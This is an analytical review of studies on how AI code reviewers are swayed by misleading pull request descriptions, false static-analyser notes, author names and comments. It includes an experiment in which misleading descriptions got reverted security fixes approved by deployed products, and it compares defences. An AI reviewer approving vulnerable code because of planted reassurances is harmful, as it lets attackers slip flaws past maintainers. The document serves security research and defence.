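The two kinds of flaw require different checks. To judge an out-of-bounds write, a reviewer must check whether a comparison is strict enough, and the whole fix may be adding or removing an equals sign. To judge an SQL injection, the reviewer follows a value from the user's request to the database command and checks whether anything cleans it on the way. A model told that the code is safe can skip either check by assuming that the comparison is right or that the value has already been cleaned. This account is plausible, but the experiment recorded verdicts and explanations, and a model's explanation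 may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

There are too few detections to rank flaw types reliably. A fair comparison should count only detections made for the right reason, and the most affected models had very few of those. GPT-4o-mini's eight correct detections were spread over five groups of about 50 files each. Haiku flagged around 21 vulnerable files after firm reassurance, or about four per group, before excluding any flagged for the wrong reason. With counts this small, one or two files could change the ranking.

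All the memory flaws were in C, and all the injection flaws were in PHP or JavaScript, so a difference between the groups could also come from how well a model knows each language or how the projects write their code. The cross-site scripting files could help separate the effect of language from that of flaw type, because they contain the same flaw in two languages. No such comparison is possible for the memory flaws.

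### What has changed with the models of 2026

The six models date from July 2024 to November 2025, and none is among the strongest as of December 2026. The researchers chose the four older ones because they were cheap enough for large-scale use, and argued that a stronger model could detect more flaws and still be biased. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which they added later, support this argument for verdicts, though the effect on Opus was small.

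Later models start from a much better baseline. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., October 2026) tested eight models as review agents on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the diff, the commit message and the repository, and got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The agents found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the flaws. GPT-6 sol found 76.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%.

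Wrong reasons had become less common among the best models. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported anything on a vulnerable change, its report missed the known flaw 24% of the time, while Opus 4.5 gave wrong reasons 46% of the time in the framing experiment. The comparison favors the newer model, because its agent could read the rest of the project and list several findings, only one of which had to be right. Misdiagnosis remained the most common failure. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism.

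The agents also seem to have responded to repairs in a way that Haiku did not. Yang, Yang and colleagues gave them a second version of each change with the flaw repaired. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding was wrong. The experiment didn't measure false alarms as such, since a repaired change could contain other flaws.

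False-alarm rates may have come down too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026) reported rates of 15% to 46% for leading general-purpose models judging single functions. The paper promotes a specialised model with a rate of 9.7%, so understating the other models' errors would have weakened its case. Single functions leave less room for unrelated bugs than files of several hundred lines, which could account for part of the difference from the 88% to 97% that five of the six older models showed. Even so, rates of 15% to 46% leave plenty of room to rise, so a framing experiment could test the effect of suspicion as well as reassurance.

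These improvements don't show that newer models resist framing, because the October benchmark tested each change only with its original commit message. A model that finds three-quarters of the flaws under ordinary messages could still find far fewer under misleading ones.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, June 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave eight models the same kinds of vulnerable change under varied, deceptive descriptions, and the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, held up best. Its main results include no neutral description, so they can't provide a 2026 figure comparable to Opus 4.5's fall from 95.7% to 88.8%. A proper rerun would need a neutral description as a baseline, a neutral prompt that names the flaw, and several runs per file, and would have to count only findings that give the right reason.

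## How AI reviewers treat tool reports, author names and code comments

Many pipelines run a static analyser, a program that examines code without executing it, and pass its output to the language model along with the code. That output may be wrong, so the quality of the review depends partly on how much weight the model gives it, just as the maintainer's decision depends partly on how much weight they give the model's review.

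Outside security, language models often rely too much on their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. They often did so even when they had answered correctly without the tool.

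The experiments below also tested models and not people. They concern security flaws, except for those on whether code is correct.

### True and false notes from a static analyser

Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, such as copies and array accesses. Its notes state which checks protect each operation and which protections are missing. For the vulnerable version of `read_name`, a true note would state that nothing limits `len` before the call to `memcpy`. A false assurance would state that line 3 checks `len`, although line 3 only reads the value from the packet. A false alarm on the repaired version would state that the check on `len` is missing. A model could refute either false note by reading the function.

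The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 model configurations from four Chinese vendors, the newest from July 2026. True notes from the analyser hardly helped. Showing two DeepSeek models everything it had found raised their accuracy by about two points, which could easily be chance.

The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes | Vulnerable functions flagged: false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | Repaired functions cleared: false alarm |
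|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances clearly misled deepseek-chat. The measured effect on deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but is based on only 29 functions. When given false alarms, all four models cleared more repaired functions, two of them significantly more, although the alarms should have had the opposite effect. Liu and Gao attribute this to the alarm directing the model to the operation, where it finds the supposedly missing check.

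They then wrote down their hypothesis and tested seven new models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. The asymmetry measure *A* averaged 0.16 across the new models (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24).

This is better evidence than the five-prompt framing experiment that reassurance is the stronger influence, because deepseek-chat's flagging rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. It flagged only about a third of the repaired functions when the notes were true, and even fewer after a false alarm.

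The table probably overstates the harm from a false assurance. The true notes on a vulnerable function usually include a correct warning about the flaw, and the false assurance replaces that warning. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes had raised detection by about six points over no notes. That gain wasn't statistically significant and came from a slightly different set of functions, but it suggests that perhaps half of the 11-point fall is due to losing a useful warning.

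### Checking alarms and accepting assurances

The models' written answers suggest that they checked alarms more often than assurances. deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in 28%. For kimi-k3, one of the new models, the figures were 61% and 24%. Models typically responded to an alarm by quoting the check and calling the note a false positive, but they more often restated an assurance as fact and went on to other operations. The exception was qwen-plus, which disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

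False assurances might simply be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent instead of finding one that is present. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to check each claim against the code:

| Claim | Share that the model rejected |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True alarm | 45% |

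The model could recognise most false assurances when asked to, so it missed them during the audits mostly because it didn't check them. Some misses may also have occurred because false assurances are harder to recognise than false alarms. The model rejected every false alarm about a function in 48 of 57 cases, but every false assurance in only 36.

The table also shows that the model rejected nearly half of the true alarms. Some of its resistance to false alarms therefore came from a tendency to reject alarms whether or not they were true, which is a serious fault in a security reviewer. However, a true alarm meant only that the function lacked a protection, and the model may have rejected some because it treated the protection as unnecessary. It was much better at telling true assurances from false ones.

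According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or because they trust the system's judgement over their own. The behaviour of deepseek-chat resembles the first case. The agents that Yang, Song and colleagues tested sometimes questioned a wrong result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, so noticing an error may not always stop an agent from accepting it.

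### Rewording the notes, checking them separately and committing first

Changing how the notes were presented did little to stop models from following false assurances. The most promising change reworded each assurance as a claim to verify. On the functions where Liu and Gao first tried this, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on other functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had chosen this presentation because it did best of four on a small sample, and choosing that way tends to exaggerate the effect.

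Printing the cited line of code next to each note didn't improve detection under false assurances either. In Liu and Gao's test, a model could read an assurance that line 12 checks a value and see beside it that line 12 contains only `return -1;`. Removing all assurances didn't help, and detection with true notes fell by ten points.

It worked better to check the claims in a separate request and then show the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was significant. During development, Liu and Gao also tried silently removing the contradicted claims, which helped only about half as much as showing them,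 because removing a claim doesn't direct the model to the operation it described.

Committing to a verdict first reduces over-reliance in people, but it did little to protect deepseek-chat from false assurances. Liu and Gao had the model audit the function without notes, then reconsider after seeing them. Its detection under false assurances rose by only five points. The main benefit was that true notes became more useful, raising accuracy by five points. Liu and Gao tested this only on their development set, so both gains need confirmation.

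The second request also included a warning that the tool is sometimes wrong, and instructions to quote the relevant code and keep the verdict unless a confirmed note gave reason to change it. The gains may have come from these additions rather than from having the model give a verdict before seeing the notes. Giving the same warning and instructions to a model that sees the notes from the start would be a cleaner test.

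### Earlier verdicts and author names

A tool's overall verdict affects models differently from a note about a particular line. Shahriar and colleagues told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function either safe or vulnerable:

| Model | Detection: marked safe | Detection: neutral | Detection: marked vulnerable | Change in detection, safe to vulnerable (points) | Change in false alarms, safe to vulnerable (points) |
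|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 81.7% | 91.3% | 91.0% | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 28.3% | 52.2% | 69.2% | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3% | 32.6% | 45.7% | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20.9% | 39.3% | 48.6% | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 75.6% | −9.4 | −13.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 81.1% | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 73.1% | 89.2% | +28.1 | +32.4 |
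| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.7% | +4.3 | +5.3 |

Detection and false alarm rates rose and fell together, as they did across the whole study, even in the two models that shifted in the opposite direction to the stated verdict. The verdict mostly changed how readily the models flagged code, rather than how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

In most of these models, a "vulnerable" verdict increased false alarms. This seems to contradict Liu and Gao, who found that false reports of vulnerabilities backfired. They suggest that the results differ because a model can check some claims more easily than others. It can compare a note that line 12 lacks a bounds check with line 12, but a verdict on the whole function gives it no specific line to check. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and baselines, and nobody has yet compared vague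 and specific versions of the same false report.

Shahriar and colleagues also attributed the code either to a newly hired junior developer or to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. On average, the five open-weight models' detection rate was 18 percentage points higher when the code was attributed to the junior developer. Much of this gap came from lower detection under the engineer's name. Mistral's rate, for example, was 17.5 points below the neutral condition for the engineer and 6 points above it for the junior developer. In the experiments on provenance labels, people also tended to favour the source that sounded more competent.

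The three commercial models reacted much less to who the author was. Claude judged 12 vulnerable C and C++ functions safe only when they were attributed to the engineer, and 15 only when they were attributed to the junior developer. Shahriar and colleagues read this as two opposing biases that cancel out. But randomness in the model's output could also have produced these 27 changed verdicts among 435 functions, and only repeated runs with an identical prompt would make it possible to distinguish bias from randomness.

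Mentioning an author in the prompt affected Claude's results more than which author was mentioned. Claude detected 73% of flaws with no author, 83% with the engineer and 82% with the junior developer, while false alarms rose from 63% to about 80% and 78%, respectively. The choice of author did make a difference in Java, where Claude detected 71% of the flaws in the engineer's code and 61% in the junior developer's. A reviewer who trusted the engineer more would be expected to detect fewer flaws in the engineer's code.

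Author names also influence models that review scientific papers. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that model reviewers consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. The effect may be larger for scientific papers than for short functions, because the quality of a paper is harder to judge.

The wording of the task had the most consistent effect. All eight models flagged more code when asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. For C and C++, the difference in detection ranged from 6 points for Gemini to 30 for Qwen. I wouldn't call all of this bias because, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, the two prompts set different tasks. Projects that write their own review prompts still have reason to ask for violations and then measure the extra false alarms.

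### Comments that influence judgements of correctness

Almost all the models in the security experiments were poor at telling vulnerable code from repaired code, so it is useful to see what cues do to a more capable reviewer. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct. For each of five languages, they took 200 problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, then added superficial changes that didn't affect how the programs ran. These are GPT-4o's results for Python, with *d′* calculated from the two acceptance rates:

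| Change to the code | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 |
| Comment says the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 |
| Comment implies an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 1.29 |
| Comment implies a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 |
| Comments misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 |
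| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 |

Discrimination barely changed, and with 200 programs of each kind, the differences in *d′* could be due to chance. GPT-4o discriminated far better than GPT-4o-mini did in the security experiment, yet the cues still mainly moved its decision threshold. So the threshold shift isn't limited to reviewers who are guessing.

The comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, but a careful human reviewer might also hesitate over a program whose comments describe a different task. The comment claiming that the code was correct is a clearer case of bias, because anybody can write it and it contains no argument. It raised LLaMA 3.1 70B's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 16.5% to 41.9%.

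Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The misleading task descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. Writing tests first roughly halved the shifts on incorrect programs, but accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

The models in that experiment are old, but the problem also affects newer ones. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models, including reasoning models, as judges of code and found all of them sensitive to misleading comments and variable names.

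### A benchmark where misleading comments failed

Misleading comments made almost no difference when Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tried them on security reviewers. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and showed them to eight models with and without comments that falsely vouched for the code's safety:

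| Model | Detected without comments | Detected with misleading comments | Flaws lost | Flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
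| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

More elaborate comments were no better at preventing detection. They seemed to improve it, but Thornton traced most of the improvement to testing them on 30 easier programs, none of them in Java.

The benchmark could have missed a small effect in any one model. If comments lowered a model's detection rate by five percentage points, a test on 100 programs would find a significant difference less than 40% of the time. But a large effect across all eight models is very unlikely, because with the comments they missed a total of 48 flaws they otherwise caught and caught 53 they otherwise missed. High detection rates wouldn't hide the effect of reassuring comments either, since a model that catches 95% of the flaws could still catch far fewer.

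Thornton's scoring method could hide some of the effect. A model got credit if its answer contained a keyword for the flaw, and a misleading comment may contain the same keyword. A model that repeated the comment's denial could therefore count as having found the flaw. Only the programs with comments had a denial to repeat, so this bias would not cancel out between the two conditions, although Thornton argues that any scoring bias does because both used the same keywords. A check of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments found one that repeated the denial, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in five.

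The benchmark also had no repaired programs, so it couldn't measure whether the comments reduced false alarms. The comments might have made models less likely to flag borderline code, even though the models still reported obvious flaws.

### What could reconcile the results

Model strength explains part of the disagreement. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, the open-weight models were about six times as susceptible to author names as the commercial ones, and most of the models Thornton tested were strong for early 2026. But the results also differed for Llama 3.3, which both studies tested. Its detection fell by 24 points when Shahriar and colleagues included an earlier "safe" verdict in the prompt, and by one point when Thornton added misleading comments.

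Sample size can't explain that contrast, because a rough 95% interval for Thornton's Llama result allows a fall of about ten points at most. The model found Thornton's flaws easier to detect, but that isn't enough to explain it either. The same shift in decision threshold that the "safe" verdict caused would have cut the model's detection rate on Thornton's programs from 72% to about 48%.

A model doesn't reliably discount a claim just because it appears in the code under review. Moon and colleagues also put their cues in code comments, and these comments changed the models' verdicts. The type of cue may still matter, since a verdict in the prompt comes from whoever requested the review, while a comment is part of the code being reviewed.

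The type of flaw is a more promising explanation. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional static analysers could detect every flaw in them. Shahriar and colleagues found that author names shifted detection by 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, but by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. However, an explicit earlier verdict still shifted detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern by about 13 points, so the type of flaw probably isn't the whole explanation. Thornton's scoring may account for some of the rest.

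One of their examples of a recognisable pattern is a `memcpy` without a length check, which is the flaw in `read_name`. A strong model would probably notice it regardless of the comments. But no pattern in the function can show whether the contributor's claim about the callers is true.

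## Whether the bias can be exploited, and which defences work

In the revised version of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that misleading descriptions got known security vulnerabilities past deployed review products built on language models in most of the cases they tested. They worked on isolated copies, so no real project merged the vulnerable code.

### How far the result reaches

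In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked GitHub Copilot, with GPT-4 selected, to review 34 pull requests that each undid a security fix. They counted 12 of these attempts (35%) as successful, but Copilot recommended accepting the change in only six of the 12. In the other six it gave mixed advice. For example, it praised one change for simplifying the code but warned that the program might no longer enforce an array's bounds. A maintainer who read that warning might well have looked again, so a stricter count would include only the six clear recommendations, or 18% of the 34 pull requests.

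The researchers chose these 34 files, out of 247, because all four models in the first version's framing experiment had missed the flaw after firm reassurance. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how often Copilot would fail on ordinary vulnerabilities. Copilot still rejected 22 of the 34 changes. It may have done better than the four models because it saw a diff, which isolates the deleted lines, while they had to read whole files.

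The test of Claude Code was closer to real use. The 17 vulnerabilities in the test came from ten open-source projects that already used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the researchers ran each project's own review prompt on a local copy. They didn't let the agent install packages or run code, so it might have caught fewer vulnerabilities than an agent that could run the program.

An experienced security researcher checked that each change undid the original fix. That doesn't prove the vulnerability came back, because code elsewhere in the project might still have blocked an attack, so some of the approvals may have been less wrong than they look.

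The March version also did not show whether Claude Code would have caught these flaws under an ordinary description. In the revision, when changes carried no misleading text, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16, so the code itself was rarely too hard for them to review. Crude claims of safety gave the attacker no reliable advantage, which fits Thornton's finding that false comments barely affected detection. A project that tests its own reviewer only with crude claims could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

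The models in the March version are now old, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default at the time. In the later benchmark by Melo and colleagues, deceptive descriptions misled the strongest models least, but no known study has repeated the test on deployed products with the models of late 2026.

### What removing the author's text restored

Mitropoulos and colleagues tried their defences on the changes that had got through. For Copilot, they removed nothing and only told it to disregard the author's text. For Claude Code, they first removed the description, and then added an instruction for the cases that still got through:

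| Product | Text removed | Text the reviewer was told to ignore | Changes then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | None | Title, description and commit messages | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Code | Description | None | 11 of 16 |
| Claude Code | Description | Commit metadata | 15 of 16 |

With the description removed, Claude Code still missed five of the 16 changes. In two of those five, it cited a code comment, which the researchers had left in place, as a good explanation of the change. Redacting only the description is therefore incomplete, since an author can make the same claim in a comment or a commit message.

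With the added instruction, Claude Code rejected four of the remaining five changes. The flaw in the fifth affected only unusual configurations, and the agent found no issues with that change under any condition. Some reviews still referred to metadata the agent had been told to ignore.

Copilot's perfect score is unlikely to be luck. If it had rejected each change with the 65% probability seen in the first round, it would have rejected all 12 in a second round about once in 185 tries. But the instruction may have made Copilot more likely to object to any deleted check, whether or not the check mattered. The researchers didn't test these defences on harmless changes, so we don't know how many of those the reviewers using these defences would block.

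### Telling the model to ignore the text

Instructions were much less effective in a larger test. Shahriar and colleagues built a simulated review tool and gave eight models C and C++ functions with forged metadata. Of the vulnerable functions each model had caught without the metadata, they counted how many it called safe with it. A short instruction told the model to judge only the code's logic. A detailed one listed the kinds of text the author controls and warned that any of it might be adversarial.

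| Model | Missed with forged metadata | With short instruction | With detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
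| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

The detailed instruction nearly solved the problem for GPT and Gemini. Their remaining misses may be little more than run-to-run variation, because the measure counts changes from "vulnerable" to "safe" but not the reverse. The open-weight models still missed 39% to 88% of the flaws they had caught before.

Claude did worse with the instructions. With the detailed one, its misses rose from 52 to 81 of 330 functions, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. The rise with the short one was smaller and could easily be chance. Shahriar and colleagues don't explain the effect, but it means a project can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning will do no harm.

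This test also left out repaired functions. The instruction may have helped GPT and Gemini judge the code on its own merits, or it may only have lowered their decision thresholds. I suspect lower thresholds explain at least part of the gain, because detection and false alarms moved together so closely in the rest of that study.

Thornton also tried warning the models to treat all comments as untrusted. The number of flaws that models missed only when false comments were present fell from 14 to four. This drop is hard to interpret because the comments had no clear net effect even without the warning.

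Redaction is more dependable for the text it covers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which isn't about code, points out that information a model never receives can't bias its answer. The study let models send an edited version of a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore a person's race and gender, a Qwen model used this option in 30% of cases and a GPT model in 24%. A project that wants redaction should therefore have ordinary software remove the text before the AI reviewer starts, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

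However, no project can remove everything the author has written. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a benchmark for security review of pull requests, warns that tests may encode the same false assumption as a comment. Names can also mislead, as when a function called `validate_length` doesn't validate anything. Mitropoulos and colleagues suggest replacing such names with neutral ones, but GPT-4o accepted somewhat more incorrect programs when Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random ones.

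### What a reviewer loses without the explanation

The descriptions that authors write for their pull requests are useful to human reviewers. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, not limited to security changes, and asked 64 developers how important each element of a description is. The developers most valued a statement of the change's purpose and an explanation of the code. Pull request authors were also more likely to write a description when the change was complex and a reviewer would most need one.

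But Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 34% of pull requests have no description. An AI reviewer has to handle those anyway, and a project could start by measuring how well it reviews them.

How much a security review loses without the change description depends on whether the reviewer can find the missing information in the code. In the `read_name` example, an agent without the description sees a deleted length check and can read the callers to find out whether it was needed, so it loses very little. Suppose a change removes the login requirement from a web page. This is a serious flaw if the page shows customer records, but it is intended if the project has decided to make the page public. The code may not show which is the case, so a reviewer without the description will either raise a false alarm or guess.

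Shahriar and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI reviewer first assesses the code's security without the description and commit message, then uses them to check whether the code does what the author intended. They haven't tested it. The second step would need some restriction, because the author's explanation could lead the reviewer to drop a finding from the first. I would let the second step add findings or attach the author's reply to an existing one, but never delete any.

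Removing the author's name and the branch name does less harm to the review, because they tell a reviewer little about the code. But they also had the weakest misleading effect on most of the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested, so removing them wouldn't protect a project much.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* instead lets its reviewers read the author's text, but requires them to treat it as untrusted and verify every claim against the implementation and the rest of the repository. For `read_name`, a reviewer would have to open each caller and look for the check that the description mentions. This keeps the useful part of the description, but it is difficult to get a model to do it reliably. In Liu and Gao's experiments, rewording assurances as claims to verify gave uncertain gains, while checking them in a separate request worked better.

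According to Shahriar and colleagues, CodeRabbit, Copilot's code review and the open-source tool PR-Agent all put the author's metadata into the prompt without separating it from the code. PR-Agent does warn the model that descriptions and commit messages may be unreliable, but in the table above, this kind of defence worked for some models and failed for others.

### Checks that don't depend on the author's words

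Thornton compared several defences against false comments and advises against stripping comments, because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. The evidence for this advice is weak, because Thornton elsewhere treats the same difference as statistically insignificant, and the comments were false, so they can't have contained much helpful context. Stripping accurate comments might do real harm, but Thornton didn't test that in this comparison.

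Giving the models a static analyser's findings to verify worked best, with 96.9% detection. Reviewing each program twice, with and without comments, and keeping every finding from either pass gave 96.1%. Both figures make the defences look better than they are. Static analysers can detect every flaw in Thornton's benchmark, but not every flaw in real projects. Combining the findings from two passes can only add flags, and Thornton didn't count false alarms. Still, a second pass without the author's text is a sensible use of redaction, because the project keeps the first pass.

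When an attack undoes an old security fix, the project's history still contains that fix. Ordinary software could therefore compare each proposed change with past security fixes and alert a maintainer if one is removed, regardless of how the change is described. Mitropoulos and colleagues point out that this wouldn't stop an attacker who writes a new vulnerability.

Clear records of past security fixes may also help. In their test, Claude Code consistently rejected the change to a project called shakapacker, probably because the message on the original fix began with a prominent security warning. This is a single case, but labelling security fixes takes little effort. Redaction should cover only the proposed change, because hiding the messages on older commits would also hide such warnings from the reviewer.

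Another protection is to let the AI reviewer raise objections but not approve changes. Misleading text could still stop it from objecting, but the lack of an objection wouldn't count as approval. The media-player project xbmc, by contrast, tells its agent to approve a pull request if everything looks good.

Mitropoulos and colleagues go further and suggest that projects could, for now, switch off AI security review for untrusted contributors and rely more on human reviewers. This would prevent false confidence, but the project would also lose a tool that catches most of these flaws when the description isn't misleading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well human reviewers would catch the flaws instead.

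### Human reviewers

Nobody has tested that, including Mitropoulos and colleagues, who only expected people to be suspicious.

Human review has failed without AI. In the 2021 "hypocrite commits" study, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions, and some got past its reviewers. In 2024, the developer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A trusted maintainer had added it, disguised as routine maintenance.

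These cases don't give a failure rate comparable to the AI reviewers' results. The XZ case also depended on trust in a person, which removing a misleading description wouldn't have changed. Still, the cases are reason enough to doubt that handing a change to a human reviewer makes it safe, especially if the reviewer has little time.

### Responses from maintainers and vendors

Mitropoulos and colleagues shared their findings with maintainers of some of the affected projects before submitting the paper. They received constructive feedback, including from Strapi's security team, and several maintainers wanted to discuss ways to reduce the bias. The revised version also reports responses from whodb, a database tool, and from CodeRabbit, which acknowledged a bug. The bug's details aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned how CodeRabbit handles authors' text in general or something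 narrower.

As of December 2026, there is no known public retest of any of these products after a fix. A convincing retest would include harmless changes as well as vulnerable ones, because a vendor could pass a test containing only attacks by making its reviewer flag more changes overall.

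## How far the person who merges should trust the AI's verdict

A clean verdict from an AI reviewer should usually lower a maintainer's estimate of the risk, and an example shows by how much. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any product. Suppose that 5% of proposed changes are vulnerable, and that the AI catches 60% of those and clears 90% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 changes, 50 are vulnerable, and the AI clears 20 of them along with 855 of the 950 sound ones:

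$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{clean verdict}) = \frac{20}{20 + 855} \approx 2.3\%$$

The clean verdict cuts the risk of a vulnerability by slightly more than half, to 2.3%. Whether that is low enough to merge the change without reading it carefully depends on what the code does and who wrote it. If 20% of a contributor's changes were vulnerable, the same verdict would leave a risk of 10%.

Now suppose that misleading text raises the AI's miss rate to 97%. The AI clears 48.5 of the 50 vulnerable changes on average, and the risk after a clean verdict becomes:

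$$\frac{48.5}{48.5 + 855} \approx 5.4\%$$

This risk is slightly higher than before the review, because the AI now clears vulnerable changes more readily than sound ones. In the framing experiment, reassurance also reduced false alarms. If the AI cleared 98% of the sound changes, the risk would be about 5%, the same as before the review. In either case, the AI's approval is no longer evidence that a change is sound.

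The maintainer can't tell from the verdict whether a change carries misleading text. If only one of the 50 vulnerable changes carried it, the average risk after a clean verdict would still be about 2.3%. An AI reviewer with a good record on ordinary changes can therefore be nearly useless against an attacker.

### When the person misses what the AI misses

A second check by a person helps only with the flaws that the AI missed:

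$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{AI misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{AI missed})$$

Suppose the maintainer misses half of all flaws when she works alone, close to the rate among the reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to look for security flaws. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she also misses half of the flaws that the AI missed. If she tends to miss the same flaws as the AI, she might miss 80% of those. The table continues the illustrative example and assumes that authors fix every flaw the AI reports and that the misleading text doesn't fool the maintainer directly.

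| Who reviews the 1,000 changes | Flaws merged, ordinary text | Flaws merged, misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer alone | 25 | 25 |
| AI alone, with power to approve | 20 | 48.5 |
| AI and maintainer, independent errors | 10 | 24 |
| AI and maintainer, who misses 80% of what the AI missed | 16 | 39 |

The AI helps even a maintainer who relies on it heavily when the text is ordinary, but when the text is misleading, it helps only if she searches almost exactly as hard as she would have without it. If she misses more than about 52% of the flaws that the AI missed, the project would be safer without an AI reviewer.

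Human reviewers and an AI can miss the same flaws because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which covers bugs in general, gives a rough measure of this overlap. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the best agent caught 71.9% of the total. If their errors were independent, together they would have caught 86%. They caught 82.1%, so both missed 17.9% instead of 14%.

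Those reviewers never saw the agent's comments, so this overlap doesn't show how the AI would affect a person's review. The 82.1% is what a team would achieve if people searched as hard with the agent's review as without it. That figure also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

Adding more AI reviewers catches few additional bugs, because they tend to miss the same ones. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change three times and merge the results. One review found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. If each review had missed bugs independently, the three would have found about 96% between them, but the merged review found 68.0%. Combining three different models did no better. Merging may have dropped some correct findings, but that can hardly explain the gap between 68% and 96%.

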